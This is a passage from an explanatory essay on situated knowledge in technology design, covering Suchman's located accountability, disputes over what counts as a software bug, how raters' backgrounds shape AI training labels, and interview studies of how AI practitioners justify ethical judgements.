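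She describes three positions that designers can take. One of them, design from nowhere, is the engineer's version of the god trick. Designers who don't say where they stand decide what the world's problems are and deliver solutions to users they picture only vaguely. This suits companies that want to make one product and ship it everywhere. Designers who work this way see themselves as the creators of an object and overlook everyone else who makes it work, so nobody can say who is responsible for what.

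Detached intimacy is the position of designers who are close to their colleagues and employer but cut off from everyone else. Suchman based the idea on work by Ina Wagner, who described how technical groups focus on the parts of reality that fit their existing ideas, assume that everyone inside sees things the same way, and work in settings that keep practical difficulties at a distance. Members of a team can argue with each other and still never meet anyone who would question their shared assumptions. Suchman thought such designers in effect leave responsibility to their employer.

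Located accountability means that designers work out their position among the people who make and use a system, and take responsibility for their part in it. Suchman doesn't think this gives them control over the outcome. She admits that in a large company no one person is responsible for what everyone produces together, and that people can use this as an excuse. She thinks designers should see themselves as joining a network of working relationships, and keep asking how to proceed responsibly.

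In the early 1980s, Xerox's designers wanted its anthropologists to study users and hand over "design implications". For several years Suchman felt she was failing because she couldn't produce them. Eventually she decided the problem was the idea that one profession could package what it had learned and pass it to the next. In the 1990s she and her colleagues tried working with designers and users together, including at a large law firm.

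A big lawsuit can involve thousands of documents, and lawyers need a database to search them. At this firm, a group called litigation support read the documents and coded them for the database, working on a lower floor where the lawyers seldom went. The lawyers told Suchman's team that the coding was mindless, routine work and an obvious job to automate or outsource.

The researchers went downstairs and found a lively group of temporary workers. Their supervisor, a former paralegal, knew a great deal about databases and insisted on accuracy. Deciding how to code a document took interpretation and judgement. The supervisor thought her staff could take over some of the junior lawyers' tasks, and that the lawyers underused the database because they didn't know what it could do. The researchers also saw plenty of tedious routine in the lawyers' work, which the lawyers admitted when someone pointed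 it out.

Document coding suited the technology Xerox was developing, which could respond to marks on a page as it was scanned. If a reader circled a paragraph, the machine could store just that paragraph in a chosen file. The researchers decided to work with the supervisor and her staff to build a prototype that would take over some of the tedium and leave the judgements to the staff.

Then the firm's director of technology called to ask how the project was going. He told the researchers that senior management was seriously considering closing the coding operation and sending the documents to the Philippines to save money. The supervisor didn't know the extent of the plan, and he asked them not to mention it to her.

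They didn't tell her. They offered the director a progress report and asked the supervisor to check what they planned to say about her operation, without explaining why it mattered. The report stressed the judgement that coding involved, and said the firm couldn't automate the work or send it elsewhere without losing the value of that judgement. The design work ended with the prototype. The staff had cut costs by typing their codes straight into the database instead of filling in paper forms first. They had also successfully countered outside companies' claims that they could do the work accurately for much less. When the project ended, the staff's jobs seemed safe for the time being. Suchman hoped the researchers had helped, but didn't claim they had saved the jobs.

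The case is good evidence that the lawyers described the work wrongly, because the researchers had watched it and the lawyers hadn't. It also shows how such a mistake lasts when the people who make it rarely go downstairs to see the work. Suchman describes a similar finding in Margun Aanestad's study of keyhole surgery, in which nurses did much of the work of fitting cameras, screens and people together, but nobody thought of them as designers.

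One case reported by a participant can't show that located accountability produces better technology. Nobody tried a conventional design at a similar firm, and the prototype never went into regular use. The researchers also had reason to find judgement in document coding, since it gave them a good setting for their company's technology. Their claim that the work would lose its value elsewhere went untested. People in the Philippines can exercise judgement too, and Suchman doesn't describe how the work would have looked from there.

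The telephone call shows a difficulty in the principle of located accountability itself. The researchers were accountable to the director, who could end their access to the firm, and to the supervisor, whose knowledge they were using. When the two conflicted, they kept the director's secret and tried to help the supervisor indirectly. She therefore couldn't argue against a plan that threatened her job, although she knew more about the work than anyone else involved. Located accountability requires designers to recognise such conflicts but gives no rule for choosing a side. Readers can make this criticism, though, because Suchman published the episode.

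She ends with five commitments for designers:

1. Recognise all the work, visible and invisible, that goes into making and using a system, find your own place in it and take responsibility for your part.
2. Understand that people who use a technology have to fit it into their own setting, which may be very different from the one where it was designed.
3. Accept that no person or device has more than limited power to control how people make and use technology.
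4. Connect systems through partial translations instead of one universal language.
5. Value a variety of devices that people have skilfully fitted together over a single uniform system.

Suchman illustrates the fourth with an example from her own industry. Companies had promised universal formats for exchanging documents between programs but, according to her colleague David Levy, had produced islands of customisation. The fifth is harder to accept as a general rule. A hospital with six record systems has variety, but patients can be harmed when a drug allergy recorded in one doesn't appear in another. Staff there might reasonably prefer a single system, as long as they had a say in choosing it.

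### Who decides what is a bug?

Just as the lawyers could decide which work needed judgement, software developers can decide which of the faults users report count as bugs. Engineers have called defects "bugs" since at least the 1870s. Most definitions of a software bug compare what a program does with what its developer intended. Widder and Le Goues (2024), in *What Is a 'Bug'?*, argue that these definitions leave out a lot.

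Their best example comes from Pittsburgh, where food delivery robots stopped on the ramps between pavement and road to wait for the crossing signal. Wheelchair users who were crossing couldn't get up the ramps and were stranded in the traffic lanes. Waiting for the signal is sensible, and the robots may have been doing exactly what their developers intended, in which case there was no bug on the usual definition. The University of Pittsburgh paused its testing of the robots after people reported the problem.

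Most such complaints go to the software's maintainers, who often mark a report as "invalid" or "won't fix", sometimes because the program is behaving as they intended. Widder and Le Goues accept that maintainers know their software and may be well placed to decide, but say this doesn't make the decision objective. They describe it as a case of epistemic power, the power to produce knowledge and so influence what others accept as true. Managers and clients have this power too. In a study of 115 software engineers, many found it hard to get support for fixing even straightforward faults, because it was too much work or the client hadn't asked for it.

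From this Widder and Le Goues conclude that what a bug is depends on "who is empowered to decide". Taken literally, this would mean that the robots had no bug until someone with enough power said so, but the paper calls the robots' behaviour "surely a bug" without waiting for the company to agree. The example makes better sense if the wheelchair users were right from the start, because a robot on a public pavement shouldn't trap people in traffic, whatever its developers intended. Power affected who heard the complaint and whether anyone acted on it, which is a serious enough charge and still allows the developers to be wrong.

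Users can be wrong too. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024), a paper on measurement in software engineering, gives the example of an error message in a statistics program that the developer finds clear and the user finds confusing. It criticises researchers who wrote guidelines for sorting reports into bugs and non-bugs without asking who has to agree that a behaviour is undesirable. It adds that one person's dislike of a behaviour doesn't mean everyone affected wants it changed. If the message is short because most users want it that way, lengthening it to help one person might annoy a thousand others.

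The decisions also affect research, because researchers often test automatic repair tools on collections of bugs that maintainers thought worth fixing. Suppose a project receives 1,000 reports, 100 of them from blind people who use screen readers. The maintainers fix 10 of these 100 and 450 of the other 900. The screen reader problems were 10 per cent of the reports but are about 2 per cent of the 460 bugs in the collection. A repair tool that couldn't fix any of those 10 could still score about 98 per cent. The score would be accurate, and anyone who ran the same test would get it, but it wouldn't show that the tool failed for one group of users.

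Some researchers have responded by applying the word "bug" more widely. GenderMag is a method that helps designers find features that make software harder to use for people who solve problems differently from the designers. It draws on research into how problem-solving habits tend to differ between the sexes, and its makers call such features "gender inclusiveness bugs". Widder and Le Goues approve, because the word has a "moral weight" that motivates developers to fix things they would otherwise consider outside their job. But it has this weight because developers think of a bug as a real fault, not a matter of opinion. If they came to believe that every bug is subjective, the label might no longer motivate them.

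People have less to argue about when a program crashes. In a segmentation fault, a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to use, and the operating system normally stops it. Whether this happened doesn't depend on the developer's intentions or the user's patience, and anyone who can reproduce the conditions can see it happen again. Almost everyone also agrees that it is a defect, since hardly anyone wants a program to stop without warning. People still have to judge whether to fix it. A crash that affects one user in a million may have to wait, and a fix can cause new problems. According to Hyrum's Law, a saying among engineers, if a system has enough users, somebody will come to depend on each thing it does, including its mistakes.

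So the crash and the robots differ mainly in how much people's purposes overlap. A formal specification, an exact statement of what a program must do, can make a fault like the robots' as easy to check as a crash. But the first version of the article, *What is a "bug"?* (2024), points out that software rarely has a complete specification, and that somebody has to write it. If the robots' specification had only required them to wait at the kerb until the signal changed, a computer could have proved that they met it even while people in wheelchairs were stuck in the road.

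## Do the human judgements that train AI depend on who gives them?

Nobody has specified exactly what makes a comment offensive or an answer helpful, so developers who want a program to recognise either one collect examples, pay people to judge them, and train the program to imitate the judgements. They call the judging annotation, and the people who do it annotators or raters.

### From ratings to a chatbot's behaviour

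Training a filter for offensive comments is fairly simple. Raters mark thousands of comments as offensive or not, and developers adjust the filter until its output matches the marks. Chatbots also learn from preference ratings, usually in four steps:

1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same question.
2. A rater picks the better one.
3. Developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer and to give each answer a score.
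4. They adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the raters' choices. According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), the major companies employ teams of full-time annotators to make these choices.

Suppose raters compare two chatbot answers to someone who asks whether to report a colleague for drinking at work. One answer is to report the colleague, and the other is to talk to them first. Raters who care most about rules may prefer the first answer, and raters who care most about loyalty the second. If most raters pick the first, the chatbot learns to give that kind of advice to everyone. The choice also records very little of what a rater thinks, because a rater who dislikes both answers still has to pick one.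 *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) adds that comparing pairs tends to favour answers that sound assertive.

When raters disagree, developers usually take a majority vote, average the ratings or ask an expert to decide. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 48 that used a simple majority and 27 that brought in extra raters. More than half of the datasets, 78, gave no demographic information about their raters.

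### Ten raters and one label

Suppose ten people rate a comment that calls a family by an old nickname for immigrants from a certain region. Seven have no connection with the region, and three come from families who emigrated from it.

| Raters | Number | Marked it offensive | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection with the region | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| Family from the region | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Everyone | 10 | 4 | 40% |

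Four of ten is a minority, so the label is "not offensive". A filter trained on labels like this will let the nickname through, and the label won't show that everyone the nickname refers to objected. Averaging can also mislead. If the six who didn't mind had given the comment 1 on a five-point scale and the four who did had given it 5, the average would be 2.6, suggesting that the comment was moderately offensive, which none of them thought.

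The label also depends on whom the developer recruits, even if nobody changes their mind. With five raters from each group and the same rates of objection, an average of about 5.7 of the ten would object, and the label would usually be "offensive".

Ratings sometimes split sharply between groups of raters. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, give the example of an online comment asking how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". None of the eight raters from countries with more secular values found it harmful, but all five from countries with more traditional values did.

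A trained model inherits such splits. A filter that passes the nickname is right by the majority label, but it agrees with 86 per cent of the first group and nobody in the second. Scott Cambo and Darren Gergle drew on Haraway to describe this as model positionality, the idea that a model has a social position of its own, which may differ from its developer's. *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity* (Cambo, 2022) describes how they built a "fingerprint" for each rater, recording which comments the person had judged and how. They could also make one for a model and see whose judgements it resembled. They tried this on a set of Wikipedia comments that more than 3,000 people had labelled. A developer can use these fingerprints to examine whom a model is accurate for, as well as how accurate it is.

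"Position" is a loose word here, since a filter has no body or social life and the method shows only a resemblance between judgements. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with raters in a similar way and found that the social groups a model came closest to varied from model to model.

### How much does background explain?

Researchers needed data that kept each person's rating and recorded something about the person, and two datasets became standard. For DICES, released in 2023, about 120 people in the United States and India rated the safety of 990 chatbot conversations, with about 50 ratings per conversation. For PRISM, released in 2024, about 1,300 people from many countries rated their own conversations with chatbots. No two people in PRISM rated the same conversation, so it is hard to tell whether a low rating was due to a strict rater or a bad conversation.

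In more recent studies, the text being rated usually affects the ratings much more than the rater's background does. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Features of the requests explained about 27 per cent of the variance (the spread of the ratings). The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. Part of the gap comes from the design, since Li and colleagues chose requests ranging from harmless to clearly harmful.

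Saakyan and colleagues searched more than 1,000 records and found only eight datasets that gave both the raters' demographics and where they came from. Age, gender and ethnicity accounted for about 5 per cent, on average, of the variation in how strict raters were. Cultural background accounted for about as much, and it still improved predictions in six of the eight datasets after controlling for demographics. These figures cover only the variation between raters, so the shares of total variance would be smaller.

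Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed tweets that people had labelled as sexist or not, with six raters to a tweet and 725 raters before exclusions. They attributed 8 per cent of the variance to demographics, though they also say that this share includes random error. Their own numbers suggest that it is all random error. They report a variance of 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for individual raters and 0.30 for language. Analyses of yes-or-no answers conventionally add 3.29 for chance, which is 7.7 per cent of the resulting total of 42.85. Differences between individual raters made up 13 per cent of the total, even after the analysis had allowed for demographics. Women and men didn't differ significantly in what they called sexist.

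Another test is whether knowing who raters are helps predict their ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do this using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States, on five tasks such as judging politeness or safety. If the model had already seen ratings by a person, telling it their age, gender, race and education helped a little, but giving it an identity number for them helped much more. For people it had never seen, the demographic details were almost no help. The earlier gains had come mainly from raters whose combination of traits nobody else shared, so the details had served to identify individual raters.

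*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) looked at four datasets of harmful language. In two of them, no trait of the raters had a clear effect by itself once the analysis allowed for how strict each person was in general. An earlier analysis of one of these datasets, which did not make that allowance, had found such effects. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements of how to act in short scenarios. Ratings were consistent across every demographic group recorded, though most raters lived in the United States or Britain.

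But group membership can explain only a small share of the variance even when groups disagree completely about particular texts. Suppose two equal groups rate 100 comments. Everyone agrees that 45 are offensive and 45 are not, but everyone in the first group says the last ten are not offensive and everyone in the second says they are. The first group then marks 45 per cent of the comments as offensive and the second 55 per cent. Group membership explains only 1 per cent of the variance, yet it completely determines the ratings of one comment in ten. If each group had objected to a different five of the ten, group membership would explain none of the variance, though the groups would still disagree about all ten.

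Real groups of raters do split over some items, though less tidily. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four groups by their values and estimated that about 10 per cent of the items in most datasets would seem unsafe to a majority in exactly one group. A stricter test gave about 3 per cent. For many of the datasets, they counted any rating above "completely safe" as unsafe, which makes splits easier to find. Maurer and colleagues also found that the effect of some kinds of text depended on who was rating it. In one dataset, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's.

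These results count against the idea that a person's demographic group largely fixes their judgements. They don't refute Haraway, who had already denied that identity produces knowledge, but they aren't clear support for her either, since people would also have cited the results in her favour if background had explained half the variance. The evidence supports the narrower claim that ratings depend on who gives them, mostly because individuals differ in ways the usual categories don't capture, and on some texts because groups differ. Some of the individual differences look like the effects of experience. In the study by Li and colleagues, for example, people who had met more abuse online rated requests as more harmful. Other individual differences may only reflect how people use a scale.

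The choice of raters can also affect the trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the same answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Ali and colleagues then trained separate versions of seven language models on men's and women's ratings. The versions trained on women's ratings wrote answers that were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic.

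Another AI model scored that toxicity, and it agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time. AI judgements also depend on which model gives them. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), several AI models judged whether chatbots' answers were safe, and the choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance.

### Asking raters what mattered

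A form can record that a rater is a 34-year-old woman, but not whether her age or gender affected her rating. For *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked raters about such effects directly. The title reverses Nagel's phrase "the view from nowhere". The 30 raters were crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. They were 19 to 67 years old, earned £9 an hour and took 32 minutes on average.

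The workers first named their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had affected their lives. Then they rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretary's job and one for beauty products, which the researchers had filled with cues about gender. The workers highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair to them, tagged them with parts of their identity, and explained the connection. Five workers later gave hour-long interviews.

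The part of a person's identity that mattered could change from one text to the next. One Black woman tagged her gender when she objected to the job advertisement's mention of a male-dominated executive team. For the beauty advertisement she tagged her ethnicity, because she thought it implied that non-white skin was inferior. People could also read the same words in opposite ways. The beauty advertisement's promise of "flawless fairness" pleased a Black woman who was unhappy with her skin, but a White woman felt it implied she wasn't pretty enough.

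Some workers revised their judgements. One had called the job advertisement very fair, then noticed that it asked for native English speakers and so would exclude fluent bilingual people. This looks like a correction, since she found something in the text that she had missed. Others mentioned the limits of what they knew, such as having no experience of disability.

The tags were less reliable than the explanations. The woman who noticed the language requirement also objected that luxury products exclude people on low incomes, but she tagged that passage with her gender.

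The task was also a strain for some workers. One man said it could be emotional to remember his childhood, and a White woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another woman was uncomfortable giving intimate information until she learned that the platform wouldn't share it. Some workers wrote very little, and one man's whole explanation was "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a choice to withdraw from a demanding task, but the answers could also come from carelessness or confusion.

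The study had no comparison group who rated the texts without the questions about identity, so the revisions may have come from the questions or just from rereading the texts. Asking people how their identity shaped a judgement also invites them to find a link whether or not there was one. The researchers didn't train a model, so the study can't show whether such explanations would improve one. It does show that some raters can give reasons that a developer could check, which isn't possible with a label alone.

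### Position or mistake?

All three raters with family from the region objected to the nickname, which could be luck. Four objections can fall among ten raters in 210 ways, and 7 of these include all three of them. So if the objections had fallen at random, the chance of this split would have been 1 in 30. That is fairly small for one comment, but a developer with 3,000 comments, each with four objections from ten raters, would expect about 100 such splits by luck.

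Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, found that the three to five raters common in language datasets are too few to link a split in the ratings to a group of raters, but that about 20 per comment are enough. With their method, gender and race repeatedly accounted for some of the splits in four datasets. In the two datasets with few raters per comment, they also found splits that no grouping of the raters could fully explain.

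Developers also need to check how they assigned texts to raters. Maurer and colleagues found an apparent effect of being Hindu on ratings of texts with a lot of slang and misspellings. They attributed it to how the data were collected, because more Hindu raters had happened to receive those texts and had tended to rate them as not hateful.

Carelessness is easier to detect, because the developer can show people the same comment a week later and check whether their answers change. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many ratings express no real preference, and recommends checking whether a person's answers are consistent, although consistent answers can still be wrong.

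The developer could test whether the six raters who passed the nickname were wrong by telling them its history. If they changed their minds on learning that people had shouted it at immigrants while breaking their windows, they had been mistaken about what the comment meant, and the three others had known something relevant, as standpoint theorists would expect. If some of the six still thought the nickname harmless as a joke between friends, they would disagree with the others about how much the history matters, and more history might not settle that.

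People outside the group a comment targets sometimes find it more offensive than members do. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members of the targeted group to texts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ones to texts about Asian people. A developer who always sided with whoever was most offended would often overrule the targeted group.

### The case for a single label

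Developers should sometimes want a single answer from raters. *Web(er) of Hate* distinguishes guidelines that ask raters to apply a rule from guidelines that ask for their own view. If a newspaper bans a list of slurs from its comments, a rater who approves a comment containing one has made a mistake, whatever their background, and other raters should correct it. Keeping the mistaken rating as a perspective would make the filter worse.

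Even where opinions legitimately differ, a single label has practical advantages. Developers need a fixed set of answers to tell which of two filters is better, and a website has to either publish a comment or not. Collecting 20 ratings for each of 100,000 comments takes two million ratings. Recording more about each rater also makes raters easier to identify.

A developer who needs a single answer can still train on raters' disagreement. Ali and colleagues compared ways of combining ratings before training. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, averaging by 0.229 and majority vote by 0.158. Using only answers that all raters agreed on reduced it by 0.039, probably in part because raters had disagreed on 85 per cent of the answers, which left little to train on. Keeping every rating also gave the models more examples than majority vote did, but that can't fully explain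 the difference, because averaging worked nearly as well even though, like voting, it gives only one rating per answer. Unlike a vote, an average reflects how strongly the minority felt.

The developer still has to choose a rule for deciding which comments to remove. One option is to remove a comment whenever most raters in any group object, which would remove both the nickname and the complaint about the Catholic Church. The ratings show who objected to each comment, but the developer has to decide whether offending Catholics and insulting immigrants should count in the same way, and be ready to defend that decision to both groups.

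## How do AI practitioners justify ethical judgements?

Developers usually have to defend a filter to their colleagues before they can defend it to Catholics and immigrants. The interviews behind Widder's footnote on objectivity are about which reasons AI practitioners accept in that situation. AI practitioners are people who research, build, document or deploy AI systems for work.

Widder interviewed 75 people remotely between early 2021 and late 2023. Most worked for companies, and the rest included open-source developers, academics and activists who questioned police and surveillance technology in their area. Fifty-seven were men, 13 were women, four were non-binary and one didn't say. He chose people whose work was relevant to his question and found others through them. He had no fixed list of questions, and most conversations lasted about an hour.

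Interviews like these can show what kinds of reasons people give, but not how common each kind is, because Widder didn't draw his sample at random or ask everyone the same things. Some people talked to him about concerns their employers had ignored, so he may have heard about more failed complaints than successful ones. He says his position as a man trained in computer science who has campaigned against surveillance also affected what he found, and he accepts that someone else might interpret the interviews differently.

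### Ethics as a chore

Widder often asked people which parts of their job they saw as a chore. The most common answer was the paperwork they had to complete before releasing a system, which included questions about ethics and often a model card. A model card, a format proposed by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and several colleagues in 2019, is a short, standardized document that describes what an AI model is for, how well it did in tests and what ethical issues it raises.

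One participant's team assigned the release tasks at random. On another team, the only woman, an engineer with a master's degree, once worked out how to get a product through the process, and her colleagues left it to her from then on. Widder concludes that ethics work has a lower status than building systems, as Forsythe found for other kinds of work in AI laboratories.

The chores are weaker evidence for this than they look. Engineers may dislike filling in any form, and someone bored by a questionnaire might still care a lot about whether to release the system. A man who made deepfakes, videos in which AI puts one person's face on another's body, gave Widder clearer evidence. He said that his community talked mostly about technique and hadn't discussed ethics. It bothered him that public debate focused on fake videos of politicians, since he thought about 90 per cent of deepfakes were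 pornography. But he wanted an "objective" conversation about the benefits and disadvantages. He added that nobody knew how many people were making the pornography and that it wasn't as well made as his colleagues' work, points that would matter little to a woman whose face appeared in one of these videos.

### Model cards that fill themselves in

An engineer told Widder that a lot of filling in a model card was subjective, because it depended on his own understanding of the model and the data. He said someone else's answer for the same card "might be different". His team was writing tools to run the model on the data and produce the card's numbers automatically, but he hadn't worked out whether the process needed a person.

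Widder sees this as an attempt to make ethics respectable by making it look like engineering. He points out that Mitchell and colleagues did want to standardise reporting, but their aim was to let people in different organisations ask questions about a model. They presented model cards as one measure among many.

The engineer wanted a method that gives the same answer whoever follows it, like the thermometer in the cold office. That is the right thing to ask for in part of a model card. The hospital's dictation software might get 95 per cent of words right on a set of recordings. If two people report different figures for those recordings, at least one of them has miscounted, and a program will count better than either.

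A model card may also have a space for groups of people whom the software might serve badly. The engineer who tested it only on speakers from the south of England might write "none known", while the nurse from Glasgow would write "Scots", because she knows something he doesn't. A tool that calculates accuracy for each accent in the recordings can't supply her answer, since there are no Scottish recordings. A chatbot could write a sensible answer, and might mention Scots, but different chatbots would write different answers, so the engineer wouldn't get the repeatability he wanted. Widder's criticism applies to this part of the card, but not to counting words.

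### Borrowed authority

Other participants supported their ethical views by citing other people's work. In one group discussion that Widder watched, people cited *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a psychologist's book about errors of judgement, and *Bowling Alone*, a book about the decline of community life in America. They also cited the Dunbar number, a supposed limit on how many relationships a person can maintain, and a study from "1998 or 96, something like that". In another conversation, a participant recommended a surgeon's book about checklists and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems.

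Widder takes this as a sign that an ethical argument seems stronger to these people when it has an outside source, preferably a scholarly one. One good reason to cite sources is that other people can look them up. Anyone can open the Incident Database, read what happened and decide whether the case resembles their own. But nobody can look up a study if the speaker remembers only that it was from 1998 or 96. Listeners have to take it on authority, and it gives them less to examine than a colleague's account of something that happened to her last week, because they can at least ask her questions.

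### Grey hands

One of Widder's participants was the only woman of colour on a team making virtual reality software. People wearing the headset saw white hands in place of their own. She asked her team to offer other skin colours and to let people use the software with one hand, as another well-known program already did.

One developer first cited research on the value of diversity, according to which people would be more likely to come back to the application. When that didn't work, she described her own experience. She didn't have white skin and the device did, and if this struck her as a developer, it might strike users more strongly. Her team eventually told her that nobody had asked for the feature. They made the hands grey, which she called "colorblind" and disliked.

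Widder uses the case to show how people dismiss ethical complaints that come from personal experience. But the interviewee's research and business argument failed too. If her colleagues had rejected her personal account but accepted the same request when she backed it with a study, the kind of evidence would explain the difference. Since they rejected everything, the reason could equally have been cost, a deadline or a belief that customers wouldn't pay for it. The interview doesn't include her colleagues' side.

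Their answer that nobody had asked for the feature was still a poor one, because a woman who used the software every day had asked for it. They meant that no paying customer had asked, but they could have asked some customers what they wanted. Widder calls the grey hands a kind of objective skin from nowhere. The hands are impartial because they match no user better than another, but this also means nobody gets what the woman had asked for.

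### Whom people believe

This might be a case of what in 2007 Miranda Fricker called epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as knowers. One form is testimonial injustice, in which a listener believes a speaker less than they should because of prejudice. Another is hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't make sense of their experience, or explain it to others, because their society has no concept for it. Women who put up with their bosses' advances before anyone had named sexual harassment were in this position.

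Testimonial injustice doesn't quite fit the grey hands, because nobody doubted that the developer saw white hands on the screen. Her colleagues doubted that it mattered enough to change. But she also told Widder that she had held back. She feared people would think she had this view only because she was a woman of colour, and she didn't want to "rock the boat too much". The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this testimonial smothering, in which speakers leave things out because their listeners seem unwilling or unable to take them in. It is hard to detect, because the listeners never hear what the speaker left out.

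Dotson has also written about epistemic power, which software maintainers have when they decide whether a report counts as a bug. She argues that people who have it seldom need to question their own ways of judging, because those ways can absorb very large disturbances without changing. This explains the developer's case better than prejudice does. A company that records only customers' requests can treat an employee politely, believe what she says and still have no way to record it. Gebru described a similar response. When she proposed that people who collect data for machine learning should draw on social and cultural knowledge, someone asked what the algorithmic component of her work was.

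A claim can also be rejected because it is wrong, and the person who made it may then blame epistemic power. To tell which happened, someone has to check the claim independently of the people who rejected it. The developer's claim was easy to check because she could have shown both versions to 50 users and asked which they preferred.

Widder also found places where personal experience carried more weight. One participant had set up an AI ethics discussion with only female colleagues, and said it felt like talking about harm that was "a part of your lived experience" instead of an abstract intellectual question. She brought up foreign intervention, partly because her family came from Latin America. Another participant remembered an AI ethics class in which men signed up to lead the discussion of an article about whether Google would know that a woman was pregnant before she did. The participant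 had given birth, and it struck her that nobody acknowledged that someone in the room might know about pregnancy from experience.

A discussion among people who expect to agree is a good way to collect concerns they wouldn't mention elsewhere, but it tests those concerns less well because, as Longino would point out, nobody there is likely to object.

In one case, personal experience changed a product. A man developing a body-scanning app told Widder that his team had tried the scans on themselves. They recognised that the results could shock people or make them feel worse about their bodies, so they wrote a tutorial that explains each measurement before showing it. He said the team did this out of "passion for the user, for the customer". The virtual reality company did not listen, although it also had a commercial reason to.

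### Hunches, tickets and moral stress

Bennett (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the ethics of navigating ambiguity*, found that practitioners use judgement throughout AI work, whereas the engineer who wanted an automatic model card assumed that only the ethics part of his job required it. Bennett interviewed 23 AI practitioners and observed another at work in a company's AI laboratory. Practitioners described handling uncertainty in their materials and methods with rules of thumb, intuition and creative problem-solving. Bennett proposes treating ambiguity as a normal part of AI work that can prompt people to think about ethics, rather than as a flaw to remove.

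If building a model also takes intuition, the engineer can't dismiss ethical judgements merely for relying on it. Engineers can find out quickly whether a technical hunch was right. Someone who guesses that a model needs more training data can add some and measure the result by the next day, but no measurement will settle whether the model should exist. This makes technical judgements easier to check, but both kinds of judgement still come from people.

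In *Why do we do this?*, Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025) describe an organisation that tried to give such judgements a proper place. They studied a technical team of five in the government of a large European city. The first author spent five weeks with the city's technical teams, and the researchers carried out 13 interviews and attended 45 meetings. The city had a manifesto on the responsible use of data and a workshop for putting it into practice, in which a team does four things:

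1. It agrees what its project is for and whom it should help.
2. It works out how the manifesto's values apply to the project.
3. It rates itself on each value and lists the risks where its score is low.
4. It thinks of ways to reduce the risks and chooses which to try.

Tanya, an ethics expert who ran the workshops (Rattay and colleagues changed all the names), wanted a method that several teams could repeat and results they could share. Her aim resembles the model card engineer's, but the teams shared only the questions and supplied their own answers. The scores in the third step are each team's opinion of itself, so a 4 for transparency from one team may not mean the same as a 4 from another.

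The workshops gave people a chance to mention doubts that had no place in other meetings. Johan, the project manager, described projects that you could present in a way that met all the regulations, "but still, your gut feeling says that it's not a great idea". Nadine, a data scientist, had taken on the job of turning such feelings into work after the workshop. Every three weeks the team chose tasks from a shared list, and nothing of any size got done unless it was on the list, so she rewrote the workshop's ideas as tasks. One idea was to imagine a second user with more complicated mobility needs. She added to this task that a designer should take part, because she was worried that somebody would forget.

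Nadine's moral judgement then looked like any other item on the list, a form her colleagues recognised even though it wasn't a number. Sara Ahmed, who studied complaints about harassment at universities, similarly found that the institutions recognised a complaint only if it came with "evidence that took the right form".

She disliked her title, which Rattay and colleagues give as Ethics Owner, and said the responsibility was "just too much on my shoulder". They call her condition moral stress, a term from psychology for the anxiety people feel when they aren't sure they can meet their moral obligations. The rest of the team felt it too. They had built a model that measured how much of a pavement was clear, to help people in wheelchairs, but realised that the city could also use it to find badly parked bicycles and misplaced flowerpots and fine their owners, without making the pavements any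 easier to use. Paul, one of the AI specialists, wondered, "should we even do this?"

The team could raise the question, but others in the city government had the authority to decide it. In *Responsible AI Practices*, a literature review, Ruster names lack of power to act and perceived neutrality as two of four common barriers to responsible work on AI. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) concludes that AI developers feel responsible for more than their job description covers, but lack a community that can examine their choices. Nadine's team was better off than most in this respect, since its members reviewed each other's work and argued freely.

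Rattay and colleagues chose to write about this team because it kept using the workshop, so they can't say how typical the team was. They didn't observe the team before the workshop, and the team was under pressure at the time from colleagues who wanted to use ChatGPT for everything. So they have good evidence that the team was under stress, but weaker evidence that the workshop caused the stress. They studied how people felt about the work and don't show whether the projects turned out better.

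### Learning to throw people away

The habit of setting such feelings aside may begin at university. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), three graduate students who do critical research on AI, studied their own training. Over six months they recorded 16 hours of discussion about their experiences, and each searched the notes separately for themes. They then compared results and wrote three stories, using "we" throughout.

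In one story, students in an introductory data science course had an assignment on predicting insurance risk from medical records. They had to delete the records furthest from the norm, which the assignment called noise. They noticed that they belonged to some of the groups they were deleting. A discussion question asked them to consider that the model might work worse for people in those groups. They still had to use the cleaned data, because a computer program marked their work and they couldn't argue with it.

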